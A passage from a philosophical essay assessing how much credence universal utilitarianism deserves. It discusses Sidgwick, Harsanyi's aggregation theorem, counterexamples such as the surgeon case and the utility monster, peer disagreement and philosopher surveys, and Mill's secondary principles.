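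A utilitarian can defend him by taking the weaker version and adding that no other self-evident duties compete with it. In Skelton's reconstruction, the failure of common-sense morality is a separate premise. This makes the argument more respectable but much less like an axiom of arithmetic, because its conclusion now depends on a long survey of promises, gratitude, justice and other duties. Someone who relies on the argument should be no surer of its conclusion than she is that every one of those duties fails.

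### The conflict with egoism

Sidgwick believed both that he ought to promote universal happiness and that it was irrational to sacrifice his own, and he could not make these convictions consistent. He found it undeniable that the distinction between one person and another is "real and fundamental", and that each person is concerned with their own life in a way that they are not concerned with anyone else's. An egoist who denies that his happiness is part of a universal good, and claims only that it is the rational end for him, can therefore refuse the argument for benevolence, and Sidgwick could not see how to prove him wrong.

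These two beliefs would never conflict in practice if doing one's duty were always in one's own interest, for example because God rewards it. But Sidgwick found no intuition that it is, and he did not count his wish for such a reward as evidence. Unless duty and self-interest always agree, he thought, there is a "fundamental contradiction" in our intuitions about what is reasonable. People could still be moral out of sympathy and habit, but when duty and self-interest clashed, reason could not settle which to follow, and they would act on whichever impulse was stronger. Philosophers call this problem the dualism of practical reason.

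Skorupski (2001), in *Three Methods and a Dualism*, shows that whether Sidgwick's two principles conflict depends on how they are stated. If, on one principle, only the general good gives people reasons to act and, on the other, only their own good does, the two contradict each other. If each good merely gives people some reason to act, the principles are compatible, and it is hard to see why Sidgwick needed God to reconcile them. Crisp (2018), in *The Methods of Ethics*, favours a version of the second kind, on which a person has reason to promote her own good and reason to promote everyone's, and must judge which is weightier in the circumstances. This removes the contradiction, but someone who accepts it no longer thinks that total welfare alone determines what she has most reason to do.

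The dualism limits how confident anyone in Sidgwick's position should be. If two contradictory principles seem equally evident, their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so neither deserves a credence above one half. Hills (2009), in *The Significance of the Dualism of Practical Reason*, treats the dualism as a powerful sceptical argument that reason does not require anyone to accept any ethical theory.

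Egoists' disagreement also makes it hard for the principle to meet Sidgwick's fourth condition. Skelton asks why this disagreement did not leave Sidgwick neutral about benevolence, as his own account of disagreement required. Crisp thinks hardly any principle meets the condition. People may know that everyone has a reason to minimise their own undeserved suffering, but even the claim that everyone has a reason to reduce other people's suffering fails the condition, because egoists deny it. The condition is a test for certainty, though, and a principle that is not certain may still be likely to be true.

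### Harsanyi's theorem

Sidgwick argued at length for impartiality but said much less about why welfare should add up. According to *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025), Mill, Sidgwick and Richard Hare all took additivity for granted, and Harsanyi was the first to give compelling arguments for it. One of them is the aggregation theorem, which appeared in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955).

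The theorem concerns a fixed group of people and a set of possible outcomes, each described fully enough to settle how well everyone fares. A lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. Harsanyi wrote about what people prefer, but Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, restates his premises in terms of what is better for each person and what is better overall:

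1. For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person obeys expected utility theory. This means that one can give every outcome a number, its utility for that person, so that a lottery is better for them exactly when its expected utility is higher.
2. The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall obeys expected utility theory too.
3. If two lotteries are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall. If one is better for somebody and worse for nobody, it is better overall. Economists call this a Pareto principle.

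These premises imply that the overall value of an outcome is a weighted sum of its utilities for the people in it. A fourth premise, that the overall ranking treats everyone alike, makes the weights equal.

A small example shows why the premises lead to a sum. Suppose Carla and Dan can each get either one unit of utility or none. Let V(1, 0) be the overall value of the outcome in which only Carla gets a unit, and let V(0, 0), the value of neither getting one, be 0. In one lottery, a fair coin decides which of the two gets a unit. By the second premise, the overall value of this lottery is half of V(1, 0) plus half of V(0, 1). In another lottery, a fair coin decides whether both get a unit or neither does, so the overall value is half of V(1, 1). Each person's expected utility is one half in both lotteries. By the third premise, the lotteries are then equally good overall, so V(1, 1) = V(1,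 0) + V(0, 1).

The same reasoning with other probabilities and amounts gives V = a × (Carla's utility) + b × (Dan's utility), where a and b are positive numbers. If the ranking treats Carla and Dan alike, a and b are equal. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) also proves the weighted sum first and then the equal weights in its version of the theorem.

The premises exclude some attractive rivals. Suppose for now that utility measures welfare, and consider a prioritarian who adds up the square roots of people's welfare. She can give Carla and Dan 16 units each, or toss a coin that gives one of them 36 and the other nothing. The sure thing totals 4 + 4 = 8 and the coin totals 6 however it lands, so she prefers the sure thing. But the coin gives each of them an expected 18 units. She ranks the coin lower even though it is better for both of them, which the third premise forbids.

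Harsanyi had a second argument, in which an impartial observer chooses among states of society without knowing which person in them he will be. He thinks he has an equal chance of being anyone, so if he maximises his expected utility, he will favour the state in which the sum of everyone's utilities is greatest. John Rawls later claimed that people choosing without this knowledge would instead make the worst-off position as good as possible. Greaves notes that Rawls reached this answer by replacing ordinary decision theory with a much less standard rule.

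### Objections to the premises

Many people's choices do not fit the first premise. They would rather have a million pounds for certain than an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they would also rather have a 10% chance of five million than an 11% chance of one million. No way of assigning utilities to the prizes fits both choices. Harsanyi's defenders can reply that the premise, as Greaves states it, is about what is good for people, and people can choose badly. This is a fair reply, but someone who thinks that a small risk of getting nothing really is worse for a person when they could have had a sure million will still reject the premise.

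A more practical complaint is that people often have no idea what the probabilities are. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* concludes that, for this reason, Harsanyi's theory doesn't apply to most of the situations in which we need ethics. It then offers a different utilitarian theorem meant to avoid the problem.

The best-known objection to the second premise comes from Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*. Suppose Carla and Dan would benefit equally from the only available kidney, and giving it to either would be equally good. The second premise then implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than giving it to Carla, because the average of two equal values is the same value. Many people think the coin toss is better because it gives Dan a chance. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, traces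 this criticism from Diamond to the economist Amartya Sen.

Utilitarians can answer that losing a fair draw and losing because a doctor favoured somebody else are different outcomes. If being passed over is worse for Dan, it lowers his welfare, and all the premises can still hold. Fair procedures also prevent corruption and resentment. But someone who thinks the unfairness is bad even if it makes nobody's life go worse has to give up the third premise, because she thinks two outcomes can be equally good for everyone and still differ in value. So whether Diamond's case undermines the premises depends on whether only welfare matters, which the theorem assumes and doesn't prove.

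Egalitarians object to the third premise. One coin toss gives a unit to both Carla and Dan or to neither, while another gives a unit to just one of them. Each has the same prospects either way, but an egalitarian may prefer the first toss because it always leaves them equal. Harsanyi's side has a strong reply: if equality has any value here, the egalitarian should sometimes choose a 49% chance that both get a unit over a coin toss between them, even though the 49% chance is worse for both. She can answer that we already know the toss between them will produce a winner and a loser, just not which is which. I don't see a neutral way to settle this, and a credence of 0.9 in the premise would be fairly generous.

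Another objection to the third premise is that people may agree on a lottery only because some of them have false beliefs. This does not apply to Greaves's version, in which everyone faces the same given probabilities. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if the overall ranking violates the Pareto principle only slightly, it is still close to a weighted sum. That result helps someone who thinks the Pareto principle is roughly right, but not an egalitarian who would make everyone's prospects much worse for the sake of equality.

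The original theorem allows some people to be given more weight than others. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, an online exposition, says that an assumption of equality is easy to add. But if we multiply all of Dan's utilities by ten and divide his weight by ten, every lottery keeps its place in the ranking. So we can't tell whether the weights are equal until we know when a unit of utility for Dan is as large as one for Carla, and the first three premises don't determine this. The usual defence is that any view that lets us weigh one person's loss against another's gain also needs such comparisons.

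### Do the utilities measure welfare?

Sen and the economist John Weymark accepted the mathematics but doubted that it had much to do with utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to add up welfare, whereas Harsanyi's utilities only represent how good various gambles are for people. Suppose that a sure 25 units of welfare are as good for Dan as an even chance of 100 or nothing. Then the utility of 25 is halfway between the utilities of 0 and 100, although 25 is only a quarter of 100. This fits a utility proportional to the square root of welfare. If everyone's utility has that form, Harsanyi's sum of utilities is the prioritarian's sum of square roots, under which Anna's money went to Dan rather than Carla. Sen therefore called the aggregation theorem "primarily a representation theorem" (quoted in Fleurbaey and Mongin 2015), meaning that it shows which formula can express a ranking, not that the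 formula adds up welfare.

Greaves thinks this objection rests on a mistake about words. To say that 25 is only a quarter of 100, we need a measure of Dan's welfare that does not depend on how good gambles are for him. She argues that the early utilitarians did not use "happiness" or "well-being" to mean one such measure rather than another. Harsanyi settled the meaning by choosing a measure, and then asked whether utilitarianism is true on that measure. She calls the dispute with Sen and Weymark "a semantic storm in a teacup", though she is only tentative about what the early utilitarians meant.

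Greaves's reply helps Harsanyi more than Sidgwick, who believed that every pleasure has a definite quantity. If Sidgwick was right, the utilities could fail to measure that quantity, and the objection stands. If Greaves is right, the objection fails, but utilitarians and some prioritarians may then be ranking outcomes in the same way and describing that ranking on different scales. It would then make little sense to be very sure that the utilitarian formula is right and the prioritarian one wrong.

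Two further gaps remain even if every premise is true. The theorem assumes a fixed population, so it doesn't determine whether to use total or average welfare when an act affects how many people will exist. It also ranks only outcomes, so it doesn't establish what people must do. Someone like Helen, who believes in several basic duties, could accept the theorem and its premises and still think it wrong to kill one person to bring about the better outcome.

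### Evolution and moral intuitions

Another way to support utilitarianism is to weaken the case for its rivals. In a 2014 book on Sidgwick, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued that evolution explains many of the intuitions behind those rivals. Natural selection favoured people who put themselves and their children first, so people would probably have come to feel that this was right whether or not it was, which makes the feeling poor evidence. But caring as much about strangers as about one's own children would have left our ancestors with fewer descendants. Selection therefore doesn't seem to explain why some people accept universal benevolence, and a better explanation may be that they reached it by reasoning. If the argument also works against egoism, it breaks Sidgwick's deadlock between egoism and universal benevolence.

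Sidgwick had considered a weaker argument of this kind. He wrote that no theory about the origin of moral beliefs had discredited his axioms by showing that their causes tended to make them false. Crisp explains that Sidgwick also refused to distrust a belief merely because it had causes, since all beliefs do. A debunker therefore has to show that the causes would have produced the belief even if it were false.

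Mogensen and MacAskill (2022), in *Evolution, Utilitarianism, and Normative Uncertainty*, discuss two replies by the philosopher Guy Kahane. The first is that utilitarians need to know what makes a life go well, and evolution explains the belief that pain is bad at least as easily as it explains favouritism towards one's children. If such explanations debunk beliefs, utilitarians may be left telling people to maximise something they know nothing about. The second is that people may have reached universal benevolence by reasoning from the limited benevolence that evolution gave us, in which case any doubt about the starting point extends to the conclusion.

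Mogensen and MacAskill accept much of this for the sake of argument and ask how it should affect a person's credences. They think a debunking argument should never reduce a credence to 0, partly because the argument itself may be unsound. Doubt about whether pain is bad often makes no practical difference, because if pain doesn't matter, neither utilitarians nor many of their opponents have a reason to care whether anyone suffers it. The doubt can make a difference when opponents think it is wrong to electrocute people without their consent even if it does them no harm. Growing doubt then weakens the utilitarian case for electrocuting one person to save two, but only part of the case against it.

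In reply to Kahane's other point, debunkers argue that ordinary moral theories stay closer to our evolved feelings than utilitarianism does and should therefore lose more credence. Suppose a woman's credence is 0.4 in utilitarianism, 0.5 in its ordinary rivals and 0.1 in the view that nothing matters. After reading the debunkers, she lowers her credence in utilitarianism to 0.2 and in its rivals to 0.1, which leaves 0.7 for the view that nothing matters. She used to think utilitarianism less likely than its rivals, and now thinks it twice as likely. If the view that nothing matters has no bearing on what to do, as Mogensen and MacAskill think, this change favours acting as a utilitarian would. But she is less confident than before that utilitarianism is true, so it would be a mistake for her to report that the argument confirmed it.

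### From premises to a credence

Harsanyi's argument for ranking outcomes by total welfare has five premises, if we count the claim that his utilities measure welfare. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.9 in each. If the premises are independent, her credence that all five are true should be about 0.59, as it was for the five claims that make up universal utilitarianism. If they are not independent, her credence could be as high as 0.9, if she is certain that the premises are either all true or all false. It cannot be below 0.5, because each premise has a 0.1 chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false is at most 0.5.

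But here 0.59 is only the least confidence she should have in the conclusion. Universal utilitarianism is false if any of the claims that make it up is false, whereas an argument with a false premise can still have a true conclusion. For instance, outcomes with more welfare might be better even if expected utility theory is wrong about risk. If she would give the conclusion a credence of 0.2 supposing that some premise is false, her overall credence in it should be 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.2, or about 0.67.

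But the conclusion is only that outcomes containing the same people are ranked by total welfare. To reach universal utilitarianism, she must also accept that total welfare is the right standard when the number of people varies, and that an act is right only if it has the best outcome. If her credences in these two claims are 0.8 and 0.7, and all three claims are independent, her credence in universal utilitarianism is about 0.38. So she can think Harsanyi's argument is very good and still think the principle is more likely false than true.

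Few people publish numerical confidence levels for their moral beliefs, but the programmer Jeff Kaufman did in *Sure and Unsure* (2013), which ranks his from most to least certain. He was well over 99% sure that what matters in comparing actions is how the world will be afterwards. He gave 98% each to the claims that all people matter about equally and that value is proportional to the number of people affected. He gave 95% to "some kind of utilitarianism". On this view, each person's utility at each moment can be given a number, and a higher total is better.

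If these figures are consistent, Kaufman was at least 97% sure of the rest of utilitarianism, conditional on people mattering equally and in proportion to their number, since 0.95 divided by 0.98 is about 0.97. That leaves very little room for Sen's and Weymark's doubts, or for egalitarian ones. The phrase "some kind of" may partly explain his confidence. He admitted that he disliked something about every definition of utility he had seen, and claimed only that the idea was roughly right. A prioritarian who called her square roots "utilities" might count as a utilitarian on his list.

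The most important figure is the one for the claim that actions should be compared by their outcomes alone. Ross denied this, and neither Harsanyi's theorem nor the uncontroversial versions of Sidgwick's axioms support it.

In his last entry, Kaufman gave 90% to the view that only living humans count for their own sake. He thought that creatures stop counting in this way somewhere between babies and apes, and that raw joy and suffering are not what matters. Sidgwick included the pleasures and pains of every sentient being. So although Kaufman was 95% sure of some kind of utilitarianism, his credence in Sidgwick's universal kind could consistently have been at most about 10%.

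## How much counterexamples and disagreement should lower confidence

Utilitarianism clashes with firm moral convictions, and most philosophers reject it. Both facts make Kaufman's 95% harder to defend. How far each should lower a person's credence depends on what explains it.

### The surgeon and the monster

A surgeon has five patients who will soon die unless they get organs: one needs a heart, one a liver, one lungs and two a kidney each. A healthy man comes in for a check-up, and his organs would suit all five. The surgeon could kill him, save the others and never be found out. Philippa Foot discussed a case of this kind in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson later gave it its familiar form. It supports a short argument:

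1. If universal utilitarianism is true, the surgeon ought to kill the man if that would produce the most total welfare.
2. In the case as described, killing him would produce the most total welfare.
3. The surgeon ought not to kill him.

If all three premises are true, universal utilitarianism is false.

Robert Nozick's utility monster is a being that gains far more welfare from any resource than others lose by giving it up. Suppose a thousand people have 10 units of welfare each, and the monster could turn everything they own into 11,000 units for itself, leaving them with none. The total would rise from 10,000 to 11,000, so if universal utilitarianism is true, they ought to hand everything over. Such a being seems possible, and it seems wrong to ruin a thousand people for its sake. If both impressions are correct, the principle is false.

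The surgeon case is evidence against the claim that only consequences count, because the killing itself troubles people. The utility monster is evidence against adding up welfare, and it is also a problem for views close to utilitarianism. A prioritarian who adds up the square roots of welfare gets about 3,162 for the thousand people and about 105 for the monster, so she lets the people keep their property. But if the monster could reach more than ten million units of welfare, she too would have to give it everything.

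### What the replies leave

Suppose a woman's credence in the principle is 0.6. She thinks the probability that it would clash with a conviction as firm as the one about the surgeon is 0.8 if the principle is false and 0.2 if it is true. Finding such a clash should lower her credence to 0.27. Utilitarians have three main replies, and each helps only to the extent that it gives her a reason to raise the 0.2 probability.

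Some utilitarians reply that the verdict is different in realistic cases. Suppose that on average three of the five patients would survive the operation, that the killing has a one in ten chance of being discovered, and that the scandal would lead to thirty deaths because frightened people would avoid hospitals. In expectation, killing the man would then save three lives but cause four deaths, including his own. The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-founded the effective altruism movement to encourage people to do as much good as they can with their time and money, made a similar point on the podcast Clearer Thinking in April 2024. He said that if a fancy calculation implies that you should commit a grave violation of common-sense morality, "almost certainly you have made a mistake".

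This is a good answer to anyone who fears what utilitarians would do in hospitals. It doesn't refute the argument, because the case stipulates success and secrecy, and the principle is supposed to hold in every possible case. It may still weaken the argument a little, since people may be unable to believe the stipulations and so be reacting partly to a real surgeon taking real risks. Someone who still feels horror after carefully setting those risks aside has no reason to discount it on this ground.

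Another reply is that the intuition is unreliable, because the victim is easier to picture than the five patients. Suppose none of the six yet knew who would be the healthy one. Each would have a five in six chance of surviving if the surgeon operated and a one in six chance if he did not, so all of them would want him to operate. A critic can answer that they do know, and that a man who never agreed to the gamble is not bound by it. The claim that intuition is unreliable is more convincing about the monster. Nobody can imagine a life with 11,000 units of welfare, so people asked to imagine the monster probably picture a greedy giant, and their feeling about a giant is poor evidence about a being with that much welfare.

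Suppose the woman thinks there is an even chance that her feeling about the surgeon is only a habit, and that if it is, she would have it with probability 0.8 whether or not the principle was true. The probability of a clash if the principle is true then rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and her credence falls to 0.48 instead of 0.27. So an explanation she only half believes prevents more than half of the drop in her credence. But, as Smart saw, habit may also explain approval of utilitarianism.

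The last reply is to accept the verdict, which philosophers call biting the bullet. This keeps the utilitarian consistent, but it gives her no reason to think the conviction false, so by itself it leaves her at 0.27. She can improve on that by showing that other theories also conflict with our convictions. Someone who thinks killing is always wrong must let a million people die rather than kill one. Someone who thinks killing one person becomes right when it saves enough lives must say how many, and any number looks arbitrary. If our convictions conflict with one another, some of them are false whichever theory is true, so it is less surprising that a true principle would conflict with one of them.

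### Reflective equilibrium

The woman is using a method that John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. A person starts with judgments about particular cases and with general principles that seem plausible, and when they conflict, she gives up whichever she trusts less. She continues until her remaining beliefs fit together. Smart was using this method when he found himself unhappy both with telling the sheriff to frame an innocent man and with telling him not to.

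In *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris 2018), MacAskill calls Rawls's version of Harsanyi's impartial-observer argument "the biggest own goal in the history of moral philosophy". He says Rawls was sure utilitarianism was false and so altered the argument until it no longer led there. In Rawls's version, the people choosing don't know the probability of ending up in each position, so they put the worst-off person first. MacAskill points out that this implies it would be better for all seven billion people to live terrible lives than for all but one to flourish, if the worst-off person would be a dollar richer in the first case.

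Rawls could answer that the method permits revising a set-up because of its results. MacAskill's example shows that the revision also has results that need checking. According to MacAskill, Rawls did check them, and then considered a representative of the poorest group instead of the single worst-off person, which made the theory less simple. The method allows a person to give up any number of convictions about cases if she is surer of the principle, although utilitarians sometimes complain that it favours common sense. Two careful people who trust the principle to different degrees can therefore both follow the method and reach different theories.

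### The argument from disagreement

If two equally careful clerks count the same pile of ballots and get different totals, neither should be confident in his own figure until they recount, even if one of them is right. Sidgwick reasons the same way. If a judge he has no reason to distrust denies his claim, "there must be error somewhere", so he should become neutral. Many philosophers who know the arguments as well as any utilitarian reject utilitarianism, so it seems that utilitarians should be much less confident.

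A reason for distrusting a critic has to be independent of the dispute. If Nora decides that a critic has poor judgment because he rejects utilitarianism, she assumes what they disagree about. She may discount him if he is tired, misinformed or has something to gain. MacAskill warned Wiblin and Harris that it is easy to make a "fake" allowance for disagreement by counting only like-minded people. Some philosophers he disagrees with seem to him to be just making noises, but he thought this might be a reason to give them more weight, since he may be unable to grasp what they see.

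Sidgwick's rule seems to undermine itself. Philosophers who have carefully studied disagreement are divided over whether it should make anyone less confident. Some think that a person who has weighed the arguments correctly may keep her view. Anyone who accepts the rule should therefore lose confidence in it. One answer is to exempt the rule from itself. MacAskill makes a similar point about rules for acting under uncertainty. Somebody can always doubt the latest rule, so at some point there must be norms that hold whatever people think of them. But opponents can ask why Sidgwick's rule should be one of these norms.

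A more modest answer is to apply the rule to itself, so that disagreement about the rule lowers confidence in it. Suppose a woman's credence in utilitarianism is 0.8, following the rule would lower it to 0.5, and she is only half confident in the rule. A natural compromise is 0.65, halfway between the two. Doubt about the rule therefore reduces the effect of disagreement without removing it.

The other objection is that the rule would lower confidence in every moral theory. Helen's belief in several basic duties also has many informed opponents. This is correct, so disagreement gives nobody a reason to leave utilitarianism for one particular rival. But the objection does not show that the rule is wrong, since every moral theory may deserve less confidence than its supporters have. The objection would be stronger if the rule also required people to doubt that slavery is wrong. It does not,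 because few people now deny this, and there are independent reasons to distrust many of those who did, such as the money they made from slavery. Disagreement should lower confidence in a theory more than confidence in a verdict that supporters of nearly every theory share.

### What philosophers report

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, invited 7,685 philosophers to take a survey in October and November 2020, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. One question read "Normative ethics: deontology, consequentialism, or virtue ethics?" Deontologists think that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results, and virtue ethicists start from what a person of good character would do. The table gives PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for the 1,741 who answered. The other 44 skipped the question or did not know the subject well enough to answer.

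| Answer | Accept or lean towards it | Chose it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 32.05% | 19.70% |
| Consequentialism | 30.56% | 21.42% |
| Virtue ethics | 36.99% | 25.04% |

The remaining third did not choose just one of the three. Some combined them and others wrote in an alternative, such as pluralism.

The question did not mention utilitarianism, which is only one kind of consequentialism. For *The Definition of Consequentialism* (2022), Horta, O'Brien and Teran asked 116 specialists in February 2021 how best to define consequentialism, and 34 answered. Of the 32 who addressed maximising, 28 thought a consequentialist need not believe in maximising anything. Of the 31 who addressed impartiality, 19 thought a consequentialist need not judge outcomes impartially. On this usage, a consequentialist can think that doing a fair amount of good is enough, or that parents should give more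 weight to their own children's welfare.

The survey also included a case close to the surgeon's, in which pushing a man off a bridge would save five people on a track below. Only 22% of respondents said one ought to push him, and 56% said one ought not to. About 532 respondents accepted or leaned towards consequentialism but only 382 favoured pushing, so at least 150 consequentialists did not. Some of them may think pushing him would have bad effects in practice, and others may not be utilitarians. Probably fewer than 31% of these philosophers are universal utilitarians, but the survey does not show how many fewer.

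*Bioethicists Today* (Pierson et al. 2024), a later survey of 824 American bioethicists, 48% of those contacted, found that their general moral commitments predicted their views on particular issues. In a reply listed on PhilArchive, Samuel Reis-Dennis notes that deontology was the least accepted of the major theories in this group. Among the philosophers in the 2020 survey, it came slightly ahead of consequentialism, though not among those who chose a single theory.

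These figures should not be counted as independent votes on the truth, because philosophers learn from the same books and from one another. Suppose they did judge independently, and each had a 36% chance of picking the true theory and a 32% chance of picking each of the other two. About 63 more people chose virtue ethics alone than consequentialism alone, and that lead would favour virtue ethics over consequentialism by more than 1,600 to 1, which nobody should believe. The sample is also lopsided, since 1,004 of the 1,785 philosophers worked in the United States and the survey left out non-Western traditions.

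Selection may also distort the figures. A student who is convinced that she must do the most good may decide against a career in philosophy. MacAskill says that people strongly discouraged another philosopher, Nick Beckstead, from writing his doctoral thesis on arguments for utilitarianism because the topic seemed like flogging a dead horse. Nobody knows how common either situation is, but they could make utilitarians rarer in the profession, and their arguments rarer in its journals, than the quality of those arguments warrants.

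It also matters whether philosophers are better judges of moral questions than other people. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a study of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority believe that moral expertise exists and that philosophical training helps people acquire it. Philosophers are not neutral on this question, and MacAskill, himself a philosopher, doubts that anyone can have much moral expertise. If he is right, the views of people outside universities count for more, and most of those people are not consequentialists.

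Impressions of agreement can also be wrong. MacAskill told Wiblin and Harris that people overstate how much philosophers disagree. His clearest example was our duties to animals, where he guessed that about two thirds of philosophers accepted an obligation that few members of the public follow. But two years later, 48% of the philosophers who answered the PhilPapers survey thought it ordinarily permissible to eat both meat and other animal products.

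The surveys show that many informed people reject universal utilitarianism and that no rival theory has majority support. This is a strong reason not to be nearly certain of any of these theories, but it provides little evidence about which is most likely to be true.

### Stated credences and the splitting of theories

MacAskill applies Sidgwick's advice to himself. In 2018 he found the arguments for consequentialist positions more compelling, but he put his credence in consequentialism at only about 50% because so many philosophers disagree. He still defends classical utilitarianism in seminars, since he thinks seminars are for judging arguments on their merits before allowing for disagreement. A listener could easily think he is much more confident in it than he is.

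His credence in utilitarianism itself is far lower. On Clearer Thinking he recalled once working through his credences and ending up at "like 3% in utilitarianism or something", though this was an offhand remark in a conversation about the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He added that large shares went to error theory, the view that no moral claims are true, and to moral views nobody has thought of yet. Among "positive moral views", which seems to mean known theories on which some acts are right or wrong, he was still evenly divided between consequentialism and its rivals.

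The two figures are consistent. He did not say how large the other shares were, but suppose error theory has 40% and undiscovered theories another 40%. That leaves 20% for the known positive theories, including 10% for consequentialism. Utilitarianism's 3% is nearly a third of consequentialism's share. If we set aside error theory, because it gives no reason to do one thing rather than another, utilitarianism has 5%. If we also set aside the undiscovered theories, it has 15%. Quoting only the 3% makes him sound much more hostile to utilitarianism than he is.

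Splitting a theory into versions lowers the figures further. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 in consequentialism and thinks that, if it is true, there is a 0.7 chance that only welfare matters. Given that, there is a 0.9 chance that everyone's welfare counts equally, then a 0.5 chance that the total is what counts, and then a 0.7 chance that only the best act is right. Multiplying these gives about 0.11 for universal utilitarianism. If there is then a 0.2 chance that welfare consists only of pleasure and the absence of pain, Sidgwick's hedonistic version gets about 0.02. The figures fall only because each claim is more specific than the last, not because of any new objection.

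Rival views also become less probable as they become more specific. Helen may give 0.5 to the view that there are several basic duties, but almost nothing to any version that states exactly how much a broken promise weighs against an injury. A fair comparison is between equally specific views, so it would be unfair to compare her 0.5 with the 0.02 for hedonistic utilitarianism. Kaufman's 95% was for "some kind of utilitarianism" and MacAskill's 3% was for utilitarianism without the qualification, so part of the gap between them may come from that difference. Most of it probably comes from how much each of them allows for error theory, undiscovered theories and the disagreement of others.

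### The record of past moral errors

The philosopher Evan Williams argues that our own society is probably committing some great wrong without noticing it. Nearly every past society, he argues, did things that its members thought acceptable and that we now find appalling, and we have little reason to think we are an exception. He also argues that a society can go wrong in many ways, such as by being mistaken about who counts morally, what harms them, or what it owes them. If we had a 0.95 chance of being right about each of twenty independent questions like these, our chance of being right about all of them would be only about 0.36.

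Intelligent and sincere people can still be wrong about morality. MacAskill mentions Aristotle, who cared deeply about ethics but thought slavery was justified. He says Immanuel Kant thought that women had no place in civil society, that organ donation was wrong, and that the races differed in moral worth.

MacAskill thinks this history supports utilitarianism. If common sense contains serious errors, a theory designed to fit it will preserve them, so we need a theory we can use to criticise it. He compares moral theories to scientific ones, which we judge partly by their predictions. Bentham and Mill argued for women's right to vote and for better treatment of animals, and Bentham saw nothing wrong with homosexuality when hardly anyone agreed with him. Kant's boldest moral claims have held up much less well.

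The comparison has weaknesses. It covers only three men, and Bentham and Mill might have been reformers whatever theory they held. Quakers, who were not utilitarians, were among the first organised opponents of slavery. The test also counts a claim as correct if people today accept it, even though the argument is that people today are probably wrong about a good deal.

Mill's views on empire, which MacAskill admits were distasteful, count against the theory in a more specific way. Mill worked for the East India Company for most of his life and wrote in *On Liberty* that despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it improved them. He defended despotism by its supposed results. The impartial principle did not prevent this mistake, because he had false beliefs about the people concerned and about what foreign rule would do for them.

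The history supports impartiality and counting every being that can fare well or badly, but it does not support universal utilitarianism's further claim that only consequences count. Many of the worst errors consisted in giving some people's welfare little or no weight, as slaveholders did, and anyone who accepted impartiality and knew the facts would have rejected them. But in the twentieth century, American states sterilised tens of thousands of people against their will, and defenders of the policy appealed to the welfare of society. A rule against using people in this way would have forbidden the sterilisations, whatever their defenders believed about the benefits.

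Past errors are also a reason to think that the true theory may be one nobody has proposed. MacAskill told Clearer Thinking that our best guesses about right and wrong are probably "wildly off", which fits the large share of credence he gives to such theories. Suppose a woman has 0.6 credence in utilitarianism and 0.4 in its known rivals. After reading about past errors, she moves 0.3 to theories nobody has thought of, taking it from the others in proportion. Utilitarianism falls to 0.42 and its known rivals to 0.28. She now thinks utilitarianism is more likely false than true, but still one and a half times as likely as all its known rivals together.

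## How uncertainty about effects softens the principle in practice

Someone who fully accepts universal utilitarianism has an exact standard but must apply it with rough estimates. In Anna's case, giving the money to Carla produces 69 units of welfare and giving it to Dan produces 64. If Anna's estimates of the two totals have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 units, she will rank the two gifts in the wrong order about 36% of the time, even if she is certain that she should aim for the larger total.

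Utilitarians have therefore long advised people to follow rules rather than work out every choice afresh. Mill, Moore and the twentieth-century Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare all gave this advice, though they disagreed about when, if ever, a person may break a rule.

### Mill's secondary principles

Critics in Mill's day objected that nobody has time to work out how an act will affect the general happiness before doing it. In *Utilitarianism*, Mill replied that this is like saying Christians cannot live by the Bible because they cannot read it through before every decision. He argued that people have learned over the whole of human history which kinds of act tend to make lives better or worse, so they need not work out whether murder is harmful when tempted to commit it. He compared this knowledge to the almanac sailors use, in which the astronomical calculations are already done.

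Mill called the rules drawn from this experience secondary principles. He thought that people could keep improving these rules and should appeal directly to the principle of utility only when two of the rules conflict.

Mill's main example was lying. A lie may get someone out of a difficulty, but it weakens the liar's habit of truthfulness and other people's ability to rely on what they are told, and Mill thought much of human welfare depends on that. A lie that looks useful is therefore usually harmful on balance. He still allowed exceptions, such as keeping information from a criminal or bad news from someone dangerously ill, when only a denial will save somebody from great and undeserved harm. He wanted people to acknowledge these exceptions openly and define their limits so that they would not spread.

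The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* notes that scholars disagree about whether this makes Mill a rule-consequentialist. Rule-consequentialists think an act is right if it follows the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them, even when breaking a rule would do more good this time. George Berkeley held in 1712 that the good of mankind should determine the rule, but that "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule". A universal utilitarian can take Berkeley's advice about practice, but she has to add that a rule is only a guide and that someone who follows a good rule may still do the wrong thing.

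Mill also considered the charge that a utilitarian will be quick to see her own case as an exception. He answered that every sane moral theory recognises conflicting considerations and so leaves room for excuses. That is true, but some theories leave more room than others. Helen, who believes in several basic duties, needs a weightier duty to excuse a broken promise, while a utilitarian can find an excuse in any good effect she imagines.

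### Moore's case for never breaking a useful rule

Moore took this danger more seriously. *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), defines a person's duty as the act that will cause more good than any alternative, though he counted other goods besides welfare. To know that an act was our duty, we would have to know all its effects for ever, the value of each, and the same about every alternative. Moore concluded that we never know that any act is our duty.

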